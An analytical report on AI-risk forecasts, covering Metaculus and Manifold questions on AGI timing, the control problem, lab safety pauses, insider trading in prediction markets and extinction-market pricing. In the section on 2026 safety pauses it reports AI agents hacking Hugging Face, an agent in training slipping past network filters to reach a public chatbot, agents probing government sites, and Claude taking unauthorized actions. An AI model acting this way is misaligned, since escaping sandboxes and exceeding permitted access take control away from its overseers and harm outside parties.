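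Another panel of proven forecasters gave much higher probabilities than Good Judgment's. Samotsvety, a team that Lifland helped found, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. In 2022 its 11 forecasters gave a combined 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, with individual answers from 3% to 91.5%. They put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 38% if people developed AGI by 2070, compared with 6% from Good Judgment's group. Samotsvety's question covered every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including misuse, and this broader scope accounts for some of the gap but probably not most of it.

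Samotsvety has its own selection problem, because several members came from the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Among the five who had not been highly involved in the movement before joining, the figure for takeover was 14%, still well above the Good Judgment panel's estimate, even allowing for the later deadline. Forecasters with good records on short-run questions can evidently disagree about this one, and an organiser's choice of forecasters can change the answer several-fold.

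### How far Carlsmith moved

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters. The arguments in their written reviews had not changed his mind much, and without convincing arguments he was unsure how far to defer to their forecasts on questions set decades ahead, where their record was less proven. He was especially reluctant to defer on whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which he saw as largely a question of ethics. He also already knew that many thoughtful people who had considered the matter were less worried than he was, so he learned little from the superforecasters' lower estimates.

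Carlsmith accepted that he should move somewhat toward the superforecasters' estimates, because if higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him less worried. Suppose his own estimate was 10% before the results, and he saw a 70% chance that theirs would be lower and a 30% chance that they would not. If a high result would have raised his estimate to 17%, a low one should reduce it to 7%, since 0.3 × 17 + 0.7 × 7 = 10. The more confidently he expected the low result, the less it should reduce his estimate. Carlsmith thought he would have expected it, but he hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, so no one can check how large his revision should have been.

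Carlsmith's reasons are sound, but someone could use them to defend almost any estimate. The superforecasters could have said much the same about his report, which gave them an estimate of 5% and a long list of arguments that most of them read without being persuaded. Carlsmith did come to treat their scepticism as evidence in its own right, along with the fact that financial markets weren't pricing in explosive growth from AI and academic economists weren't expecting it.

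Carlsmith remained worried about existential risk from misaligned AI. In November 2025 he moved to the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he described himself as "substantially more worried" about this risk than the typical person there.

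## Metaculus on general AI and the control problem

Carlsmith wondered whether differing definitions could explain why the superforecasters thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Metaculus has two long-running questions about "general AI", each of which replaces the idea of general intelligence with four tests. In mid-2026 their medians were 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" system and 8 November 2030 for the first general one. A third question asks whether anyone will know how to control AI before the first weakly general system arrives.

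### Four tests for one system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system would pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could complete easily. According to the original text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges chat by text with a program and a person and try to tell them apart
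- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences such as "The cup doesn't fit in the box because it is too wide", where the reader has to work out what "it" means
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

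The system also has to be "unified", which rules out a bundle of four specialist programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress through the game.

The mathematics is no longer an obstacle. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. But the 2020 text also required that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Few companies could promise that about a model trained on much of the internet, and Metaculus has since dropped the limit. Without it, a model may remember the answers, because it has probably seen most of the exams from 2015 to 2020.

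It is harder to say whether a model has passed the Turing test. The Loebner contest ended without anyone winning its silver medal, so there is no official test to enter. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* posted a 2025 experiment in which people chatted with both GPT-4.5 and a human, then picked the model as the human 73% of the time. But the conversations lasted only five minutes, and expert judges with more time might have done better.

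The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge gives almost no points until the player has made a long series of correct moves, so a program that learns from its score gets little feedback. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on No because of this game and the rule about a unified system. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, suggest that AI could now succeed at the game. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, although this doesn't prove that it could time the jumps in an Atari game.

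The question appears to be still open as of early December 2026, apparently because nobody has publicly shown one system passing all four tests. A "confident credible statement" from a developer would also be enough, but no developer appears to have made one. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. A statement about specific tests, such as Winograd schemas and an Atari game, would have done more to settle the question.

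### Passing without being general

In January 2026, Colbourn used forecasts of this sort in *AI Risk timelines* to argue that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving that year and that the world urgently needed a treaty against superintelligent AI. A commenter, fergusq, objected that a system could pass the tests without being general or dangerous. Someone could train GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The result would be a single network, rather than a bundle of programs, and could talk about what it was doing. But the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks.

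Colbourn replied that the rules ask for a system "applicable to many problems", which a model trained for the tests would not be. fergusq answered that the rules don't forbid training for the tests. A developer could also get around the 100-hour limit by first training the model on very similar games. Colbourn accepted that someone could probably build such a system already, but noted that nobody seemed to be doing so.

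fergusq has the better of the argument about the wording, but the wording might not decide a close case. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the rules call for a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. They might well reject a system that somebody had built to pass. A forecaster therefore has to predict how three people would read the word "unified", as well as what AI can do. (The question closes on 1 January 2200, by which time the author will need a successor.)

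Colbourn then asked what a better question would be. fergusq suggested asking directly about AI that automates AI research, since that was Colbourn's real worry, but warned that this is difficult too. Another Metaculus question asks when an AI could build a programming system that can itself write a speech-transcription program from scratch. Some commenters thought models could already do this by copying standard scripts, while others may have taken "from scratch" to require a new design. Colbourn added that people might already be unable to stop an AI that can do the work of the best AI researchers, so a question that resolves only after proof of that ability may resolve too late to be useful.

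### A median that moved both ways

In February 2021, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, reported a median forecast of 2036 for weakly general AI. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 2029 to 2059. *AI safety and timelines*, an April 2022 Metaculus essay, reported that the median fell from 2043 to 2037 while its author was writing it, perhaps because of a run of impressive new models. By the end of October 2022, the median was 2028.

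The median later moved as early as 18 October 2025, the date that prompted the Manifold market on weak AGI. The question had not resolved by that day, and in late October 2025 the median was 17 October 2027. One missed median is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since half of all events should come after the median date. But it is odd that the forecast date moved later during 2025, while AI was improving quickly.

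Some slippage is normal while an event hasn't happened. Someone who gives it a 30% chance in each coming year will always put the median date a little under two years away, so that date slips by a month every month. The Metaculus median slipped faster. It was 7 February 2027 in a June 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and less than five months later it had slipped by more than eight months. Forecasters may have become less confident about AI, or they may have realised that companies had little reason to test their best models on an old video game.

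A related question gives some support to the second explanation. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) showed an estimate of 29 April 2026 for an AI that could learn the game in under 30 minutes. That was about a year and a half before the median for weak AGI, which allows 100 hours to learn it. Only 62 people had answered, and the two questions may define learning the game differently, but the forecasters who considered the game specifically didn't expect it to delay AI for long.

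### The stricter question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* has a much harder Turing test. It lasts two hours, participants can send text, images and audio, and the judges try to unmask the machine. A single demonstration is enough if the site's administrators consider it well designed. The same system must also assemble a model car from its instructions, which requires a robot body. It must average 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many academic subjects, and score at least 75% in each subject. Finally, it must solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.

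These criteria have also become dated. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* found that GPT-4o was close to the MMLU target, at 88.7%, but that most of the best models had no published result on either MMLU or APPS. Developers tend to move on to newer benchmarks once the old ones become easy. The article also noted that the APPS problems may contain errors, and if more than a tenth of the official answers were wrong, even a perfect programmer would fail.

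The model car test is the larger difficulty. *Forecasting AGI* predicted that robotics would be the last obstacle, so an AI that could do every purely intellectual task might exist for years before the question resolved. The article also warned that a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to replace people who work remotely. The question's date could therefore fall after AI can do the work of scientists, or before it can replace employees. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling the system that resolved the question AGI, but only seven people had traded.

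| When recorded | Median, weakly general AI | Median, general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

From late October 2025 to mid-2026, the median for the harder question moved more than two and a half years earlier, while the median for the easier one moved by about six weeks. The easier date was already close and had less room to move, but forecasters who had become much more optimistic about AI might still have brought it forward by more than six weeks. This again suggests that the weak-AGI date depends partly on when somebody runs the tests. By mid-2026 about 1,800 people had forecast the weak question, and the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of a date before 23 September 2026 and a 25% chance of one after 1 November 2029.

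### Solving control before a deadline that moves

The third question is whether people will solve the control problem before weak AGI exists. *AI safety and timelines* explains that "control" includes alignment and other methods, such as restricting what an AI can do. The answer is Yes only if people consider the problem solved before the first system passes the four tests. If the solution comes after weak AGI, the answer is No, even if it comes before superintelligence. The answer also depends on whose opinion counts, as it does in the markets that a named judge settles.

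The community prediction on Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved* fell from 10% in April 2022 to 1% in December 2024. The question had 211 forecasters by then, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 1% to 4%. A shorter deadline, rather than less confidence in safety research, could account for most of the drop.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that researchers have the same small chance h of solving the problem in each year before AGI. The chance that they solve it within t years is

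1 − (1 − h)^t.

In April 2022 the median for weak AGI was about 15 years away, and a 10% chance over 15 years means an h of about 0.7%. In autumn 2024, a list of related questions beside Haifisch's *Will an oracle superintelligence be developed before a general superintelligence?* showed the control question at 1% and the weak-AGI median at 13 April 2028, about three and a half years away. With the same h, the chance of a solution by then is about 2.5%. The forecast could thus have fallen from 10% to 2.5% without anyone becoming more pessimistic about the research itself. (A full calculation would average over all the possible AGI dates, and some of those are much later.)

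The meaning of the 1% also depends on how the AGI question resolves. If a company trained a model specially for the four tests and announced success in 2027, the control question would resolve No. But that model might be less capable than others already in use, and researchers might still have years before anyone built a dangerous system. The 1% would then greatly understate their chance of solving the control problem in time.

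If nobody ran the Atari test until 2040, researchers would have much more time to solve the control problem, and a Yes would become more likely. But superhuman AI might have arrived in 2032, so a solution in 2038 could count as Yes despite coming six years too late. A forecaster who expects a long delay in resolution should therefore give a higher probability, even if they are no more optimistic about humanity's future.

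The deadline can turn out to have already passed, because the AGI question uses the date when the system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if people decide only later that the system qualifies. If judges ruled in 2028 that a system first publicly described in 2026 had met the criteria, a control method from 2027 would be too late.

The rule excluding solutions that arrive between AGI and superintelligence has also become more important. In April 2022 the median gap between the two was just under six months, so *AI safety and timelines* could treat the rule as a minor detail. In mid-2026 the median from 357 forecasters was 28 months. By that forecast, a solution could arrive more than two years before superintelligence and still count as No. The longer gap might also mean that forecasters now expect a system that passes the four tests to be less capable than they did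 in 2022.

Manifold's *Will AGI create a consensus among experts* asks whether, one year after the stricter Metaculus question resolves, leading AI researchers and leading AIs will say that they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. Its price was 35%, from ten traders. This needn't conflict with the 1% on Metaculus, because the Manifold market allows more time, lets AI help, and requires an agreed plan rather than a solution. The 35% is also conditional on such an AGI arriving by 2050, since the market's creator will otherwise annul it.

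### An announcement is a different event

Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that OpenAI will announce a solution to the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment. This matches the 1% on the control problem, but the OpenAI question has a fixed deadline of 30 June 2027, so a delay in testing models on Montezuma's Revenge doesn't affect it. Metaculus opened the question on 5 July 2023, the day OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. It stayed open after OpenAI disbanded the team because it concerns the company, not the team. The forecast was already 1% in September 2025.

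The forecast sets a rough upper limit on the chance that OpenAI finds a real solution, even though the company could announce one that doesn't work or keep a real one secret. If OpenAI would announce 80% of real solutions in time, a 1% chance of an announcement means at most a 1.25% chance that it finds one, since 0.8 × 1.25% = 1%. If half of the 1% comes from mistaken announcements, the chance of a real solution falls to about 0.6%. Both figures cover only OpenAI, while the control question also counts solutions from others, and its deadline could be earlier or later than June 2027.

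Forecasts of AGI arriving similarly differ from forecasts of a company announcing it. In February 2025, *Forecasting AGI* reported prices of 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi for OpenAI announcing AGI that year, compared with 14% on Manifold for AGI arriving. According to the article, the higher prices were not necessarily mistaken, because OpenAI might make the announcement as marketing. OpenAI did not announce AGI in 2025.

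Even an announcement can be open to dispute. *Forecasting AGI* quotes criteria that required an official representative of OpenAI to announce that the company had created AGI. Brockman is a representative, but he introduced his remark in September 2026 with "For me personally". Anyone resolving a similar market covering that month would have had to decide whether the personal opinion of OpenAI's president counted as a company announcement.

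### Markets without an author

The 14% came from a long series of Manifold markets on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, with years running up to 2048. A user called RemNi created them and defined AGI as a system that can theoretically perform any intellectual task a human can, including the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience". RemNi then deleted their account, leaving nobody to clarify the definition. By April 2025, a Manifold moderator called dreev was asking traders how to settle the markets.

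dreev warned the traders of a conflict of interest, having staked a lot of mana on No. Someone who has bet on No gains from a stricter definition. Suppose they hold 10,000 No shares on AGI by 2030, and AI has a 50% chance of meeting one definition by then but only a 35% chance of meeting another. The shares are worth 5,000 mana under the first definition and 6,500 under the second, so choosing the second is worth 1,500 mana before any AI has done anything.

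dreev first proposed copying the rules of Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market with 1,100 traders that resolves to the year in which an AI passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test. That market supplied the countdown on Manifold's AI page, but its own criteria were still a draft. dreev expected a Turing test to be easier to pass than the main alternative, a "drop-in remote worker" who could do a person's job from a computer. The proposal therefore went against dreev's financial interest.

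Many of the traders who commented wanted a stricter criterion. One had bet precisely because they thought the Turing test was a poor criterion. Another argued that when AGI was near, judges would ask trick questions that many humans would fail and that AI companies would soon train their models to answer. The same trader thought the remote worker standard was also too weak, because an AI might replace a programmer on one project without being able to learn quickly from experience. Someone else suggested measuring the share of remote jobs that AI could do. The traders who preferred strict definitions may also have held No shares, so a vote among them would not have removed the conflict of interest.

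dreev also offered the definition from a separate AGI market that dreev had written, calling it an honest attempt to match the spirit of RemNi's. One trader replied that it left out the requirement to learn quickly. Another asked why anyone should change criteria that were already clear. dreev said the aim was only to pin down what the existing words meant, and agreed that they were clear enough to show that AGI had not arrived yet.

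The choice of definition hardly mattered for the earliest deadlines. The market on AGI before 2026 fell to 1.1%, and dreev said the definition made little difference to bets on the next few years. It matters much more for later deadlines, because an AI might pass a long Turing test years before it could do most remote jobs. Annulling those markets would have spared the moderator the choice, but one trader objected that this would take back people's profits, possibly years after they had made them.

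## Forecasts of what AI companies and safety organisations will do

Forecasters can predict whether an AI company will stop a training run or sign a joint statement without having to define AGI. Companies usually announce such decisions, so questions about them can resolve within a few years. Three such Metaculus questions reached a deadline around the start of 2026, and a few words in each question's rules greatly affected what the answer meant.

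### One lab without a safety team

The Metaculus question *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team …?* (2024) covers three years. In early 2025 the forecasts were 63% for 2026, 40% for 2030 and 29% for 2036. Later years can have lower figures because a lab without a team in 2026 might set one up by 2030, or might no longer be a leading lab. In September 2025 the forecast for 2026 was 64%, from 35 forecasters. The answer for 2026 was Yes.

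A single leading lab without a safety team was enough for the question to resolve Yes, so a forecast of 64% didn't imply that AI companies in general neglected safety. If ten companies counted as leading labs and each independently had a 90% chance of having a safety team, the chance that at least one had none would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With four companies, it would be 34%.

The forecast therefore depended heavily on which companies counted. In 2023, other question writers used a definition that included any lab that had, in the previous two years, carried out a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest to date. Under such a broad definition, a Yes could mean that an established company had closed its last safety team or, much less alarmingly, that a small newcomer had never set one up.

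The reverse problem affects Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier …?*, which is about joint safety research on 1 January 2030. Its 51 forecasters gave an 11% chance in June 2026. Even if ten labs each had an independent 80% chance of collaborating, all ten would do so only 11% of the time. A single company could also decide whether any frontier model is released in 2029 without an outside evaluation of its dangerous capabilities. The forecast chance of that was 75%, up from 51% a year earlier.

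### The safety pause

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all …?* (2024) had a deadline of 1 January 2026. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs …?*, it would resolve Yes if at least one of the three companies announced a pause of any length on all training runs above a certain size and cited safety reasons.

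The community prediction fell from 5% in October 2024 to 2.5% in mid-2025, and by October 2025 it was 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus accepts. An earlier question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models …?* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), asked whether each of the same three companies would pause a model before 2025 because the company had detected dangerous capabilities. None did, so the question resolved No.

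None of the three companies appears to have announced such a pause by the deadline, so the answer is No. But OpenAI did stop some of its training in the summer of 2026, and Fortune (2026) described the company's August announcement as the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety.

Two events led to that announcement. OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

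The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet …* (2026), an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives the pause's dates as 20 September to 1 October. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some work after its own incidents.

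| Announcement in 2026 | What stopped | Would it have met the 2025 wording? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Doubtful |
| Anthropic, September | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, for several weeks | No |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, for 11 days | Probably |

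OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered only one kind of training and had ended by the time the company announced it. The company's largest planned run, which is still on hold, is a better case for resolving the question Yes. The rules didn't define "a certain size", so someone could set the threshold just below that run and argue that OpenAI was pausing everything above it. This reading fits the wording, but it would make the question almost meaningless, since a company could meet the condition by postponing a single run.

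The September pause was much broader. One difficulty is that OpenAI chose the models by capability, not by the size of the training run, though the two usually go together. The other is that "with tool-use" is ambiguous. If it applies only to inference (running a finished model), OpenAI paused all training of its best models. If it also applies to training, the company could have continued any training in which the model had no tools, including most pretraining. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported simply that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Most people asked to settle the question would probably have accepted that as a Yes.

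Different wording could easily have changed a question's answer. One Manifold question listed a pause in AI capabilities "lasting at least a month" among the possible events of 2026, but neither of the two company-wide training halts lasted that long. The 2023 question about dangerous capabilities would have fit the August pause better, because OpenAI acted partly on evidence about what Astra could do.

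### What 0.1% meant

As with the control problem, the approaching deadline can explain much of the fall in the pause forecast. A 5% chance over the fourteen and a half months from mid-October 2024 is about 0.35% a month, assuming a constant monthly rate. At that rate, the forecast with six months left would have been 2.1%, close to the 2.5% that Metaculus showed in mid-2025.

In October 2025, with less than three months left, the same calculation gives about 1%. The forecasters gave about 0.1%, presumably because no company had hinted at a pause. They were right, but a forecast of 1% would have scored almost as well.

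The 0.1% forecast on Metaculus covered less than three months and didn't extend to 2026, so it would have been badly wrong to conclude from it that AI companies would hardly ever stop training for safety. At the same rate, the chance over a whole year would be about 0.4%, but OpenAI paused training twice within the following twelve months. The monthly chance needn't stay the same, and it probably rose a great deal once models could break into other companies' computers.

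In early 2025, a Manifold market with a later deadline gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause research and development on AI capabilities before 2027, compared with 4% on Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question. If the chance of a pause were the same each year, the extra year would raise 4% to about 8%. The rest of the difference may come from the wording, since the OpenAI market did not mention the size of a training run.

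Forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus also differed when the wording and deadline were identical. In May 2025 the Manifold price on the copied question was 12%, about five times the Metaculus forecast from around that time. A trader who trusted Metaculus could have bought No at 88 mana and expected about 97.5 back by January, a profit of nearly 11%. Apparently few traders thought that profit was worth the effort, since mana is play money.

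### A condition that was never met

Metaculus also had a question on whether three or more frontier labs would issue a joint statement committing to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement …?* lists the labs that qualified in April 2023 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Amazon and others could qualify by using about ten times as much computing power for training. The forecast chance of a statement was 10% in mid-2025 and, according to Metaculus, 0.5% that autumn. The question resolved No.

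Fifteen people on Metaculus also forecast the date of AGI in two cases, with and without the joint statement. The median was 16 May 2030 if the labs made the statement and 15 April 2028 if they didn't. Once the deadline passed, Metaculus annulled the forecast that assumed the labs would make it.

The 25-month gap looks like an estimate of how long the labs could delay AGI by jointly holding back. Nobody will be able to check it, because when AGI arrives, Metaculus can score only the forecast for a world without a statement. The gap may also have other causes, as in the earlier example of a strict safety law, since companies would be most likely to make such a promise if AI was advancing alarmingly fast.

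The forecasters also had little reason to think hard about the first branch. Suppose a careless answer loses 40 points if the branch counts. The average loss is 4 points if the branch has a 10% chance of counting, and 0.2 points if it has a 0.5% chance. Forecasters therefore have the least incentive to be careful on conditional questions about unlikely policies, although a government or company considering such a policy would want those answers most.

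Even the surviving branch looks neglected, most likely because few of the 15 forecasters came back to update their answers. Once the condition failed, the branch was in effect the same question as Metaculus' main one on the first general AI system. Yet its forecast of 15 April 2028 was at least two and a half years earlier than the main question's median in both October 2025 and mid-2026.

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours. Even if the letter had come before the deadline, it would not have met the condition, because only two labs endorsed it and the signatories asked for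 a way to slow down without promising to do so.

### The leak of the extinction statement

Company staff and the people who organise joint statements often know about a pause or a statement before any forecaster does. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 20 May, ten days before publication, a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew about the plan, opened markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

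Traders who had heard nothing about a letter quickly pushed the May market from 50% to 10%. A regular user called Firstuserhere, who suspected that one was coming, kept buying Yes, and so did Quinesweeper. Some traders worried that Quinesweeper planned to resolve the market falsely, and Manifold promised to correct any false resolution. On 23 May a user called Hyperion, who had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date, told two other people. All three bet heavily on Yes.

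CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market because it was still recruiting signatories and preparing its press release, and feared that an early leak would weaken the statement's effect. Quinesweeper sold his shares, removed the market from Manifold's public lists and asked Manifold whether it could delete markets at an organisation's request. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. It suggested less drastic steps, such as hiding comments, but warned that these might attract attention. Quinesweeper hid some comments and changed his username, which other users found so odd that they discussed the market even more. CAIS never contacted Manifold directly, and Manifold learned which statement was involved only after it was published.

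The insiders then filled the comments with copied messages and memes, which convinced some users that there was no statement. A few insiders also agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying shares cheaply. Jack, one of Manifold's best forecasters, was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. But he noticed that Firstuserhere would buy at up to 90% in the June and July markets and, until the last few days, at only 30–40% in the May market. He concluded that the date was uncertain, put the chance of publication by the end of May at 55%, bet on No and lost.

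On the morning of 30 May, the price was still 59%. Katja Grace, who had signed the statement, stayed up refreshing the web page and bet as soon as she saw it was public. Her trade raised the price to 92% about 24 minutes before CAIS announced the statement on Twitter.

### Whether insiders should trade

Insider trading made prices on Manifold more accurate, which is the usual defence of it. A forecast of 59% for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.81 for the 10% to which outsiders had pushed the price. But several traders had seen the release date, and a price that reflected what they knew would have been close to 100%. Insiders make money by buying from people who lack their information, so they have a reason to hide it for as long as they can.

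It is also doubtful whether the extra accuracy helped anyone. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, argued that a market might help people predict whether a statement was coming but leave them worse informed overall, because a rushed release would have had less effect. He seems right in this case. Few people could have done anything useful with a week's notice of a one-sentence statement, and organisations whose plans leak will share them with fewer people next time. Manifold apologised to CAIS for the stress, but said it would probably continue to refuse such deletions.

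Outsiders who suspect that insiders are trading also have a reason to leave. Suppose an outsider thinks an event is 30% likely and offers to sell Yes shares. Buyers without inside information turn up equally often whether or not the event is coming. If it is coming, an equal number of insiders turn up as well, so there are twice as many buyers. The chance of the event, given that somebody wants to buy, is then

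(0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1) = 46%.

The outsider should therefore ask for at least 46 cents rather than 30. If everyone does this, trading becomes expensive and the market loses the people whose mistakes made it profitable for insiders to take part.

An honest insider who avoids a market only when they have a secret can still give information away, because other traders can draw conclusions when someone who usually bets on AI announcements suddenly stops. The simplest precaution is to stay out of all markets on subjects where they are likely to learn secrets.

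### Employees betting real money

Insider trading has now been documented on markets that pay in dollars. OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information in connection with prediction markets, including Polymarket, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired. The company said its policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain. It did not name the employee or describe the trades.

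Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* reports that 13 new accounts on Polymarket bet a total of $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show who owned the accounts.

In 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket by betting on what people had been searching for on Google, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M …* (2026). His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Neither his alleged trades nor the bets before the browser launch concerned AI safety.

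Polymarket and Kalshi used to court people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets were a useful signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Both have since become stricter. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026). Kalshi now requires traders in some sensitive markets to disclose where they work and has set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). Kalshi has also enforced its rules over small sums. Fortune (2026) reported that the YouTube star MrBeast's company fired a video editor after Kalshi flagged about $4,000 of suspiciously successful trades.

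A real-money market on safety pauses would give AI company staff similar opportunities. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over before the public heard of it, and several days passed between the incident of 20 September and the news of the wider halt. An employee could have bought Yes shares in the meantime. The resulting price change would have warned outsiders that something had happened, but they couldn't have learned from it what went wrong, as they could from a report to a regulator or a journalist.

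An executive could go further and cause the event. At 2.5 cents a share, $1,000 buys 40,000 Yes shares, which pay $40,000 if the company announces a pause, though such a large order would push up the price in a small market. The Metaculus wording sets no minimum length for the pause, so stopping for an afternoon would be enough. A pause like that would do little harm, but the same incentive applies to markets on accidents, where an employee might profit by ignoring a fault. Requiring a pause of at least a month would make a staged one cost the company far more and be harder for one person to arrange.

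## Extinction markets and the problem of paying for a correct answer

Someone who knows that AI is about to kill everyone can't profit from a market on it the way an employee who knows about a coming safety pause can, because they will not live to spend the winnings. Manifold's users have nevertheless created many markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity, with deadlines from 2030 to 3000.

The prices are hard to reconcile. In early 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky's market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 stood at 13%, while another user's market on the same event stood at 5%. Markets with deadlines in 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all between 12% and 13%, which would imply almost no risk in the 90 years after 2060. At one point, Manifold's market on human extinction from any cause before 2030 had a lower price than the one on extinction by AI alone, which is impossible if both prices are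 probabilities.

Yudkowsky's market was higher in September 2023, at 21%. A side market that Accrue lists, with 21 traders, gave a 12% chance that Yudkowsky's market would be above that level in the third quarter of 2026.

### How the true risk drops out

In a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given date, a Yes share pays $1 if extinction happens. Nobody would be left to spend the dollar, so the share is worthless to hold to the end, however likely extinction is.

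A No share costs 1 − p and pays $1 if humanity survives. The buyer could instead invest the 1 − p elsewhere at a return of r a year and end up with (1 − p)(1 + r)^T. That money is also useless to a dead investor. If q is the true risk of extinction, buying No is the better choice when

(1 − q) × 1 > (1 − q) × (1 − p)(1 + r)^T.

The chance of survival, 1 − q, is on both sides and cancels out. What remains is

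p > 1 − (1 + r)^(−T).

If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, buying No stops being worthwhile once the Yes price falls to about 18% for a deadline four years away, or 39% for one ten years away. Traders should stop at the same price whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 60%. For the 2030 markets, the threshold in December 2026 is about 14%.

This assumes that the trader would otherwise save the money. A person who expects to die soon might prefer to spend it, which would remove a possible buyer of No but wouldn't give anyone a reason to hold Yes.

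Traders can still profit from Yes shares by selling them before the deadline. Yudkowsky designed his market around this. It closes without an answer at the start of 2027, when Manifold reverses the trades. Until then, gains count towards a trader's balance and can fund other bets. A trader who expects a year of alarming AI news can therefore buy Yes without believing that extinction is likely, and the price is partly a forecast of what other traders will pay.

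(The rules of the market on extinction from any cause leave one odd way to collect. They count only biological humans, so if everyone had become a digital copy by 2030, the answer would be Yes and the copies could enjoy their winnings.)

A proper scoring rule has the same problem. On Metaculus, a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of x can collect a score only if humanity survives, and that score is best when x is as low as the site allows. The creator of the any-cause market compared Metaculus' 1.4% for human extinction by 2100 with a chain of the site's other forecasts:

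0.50 × 0.48 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.40 = 3.6%.

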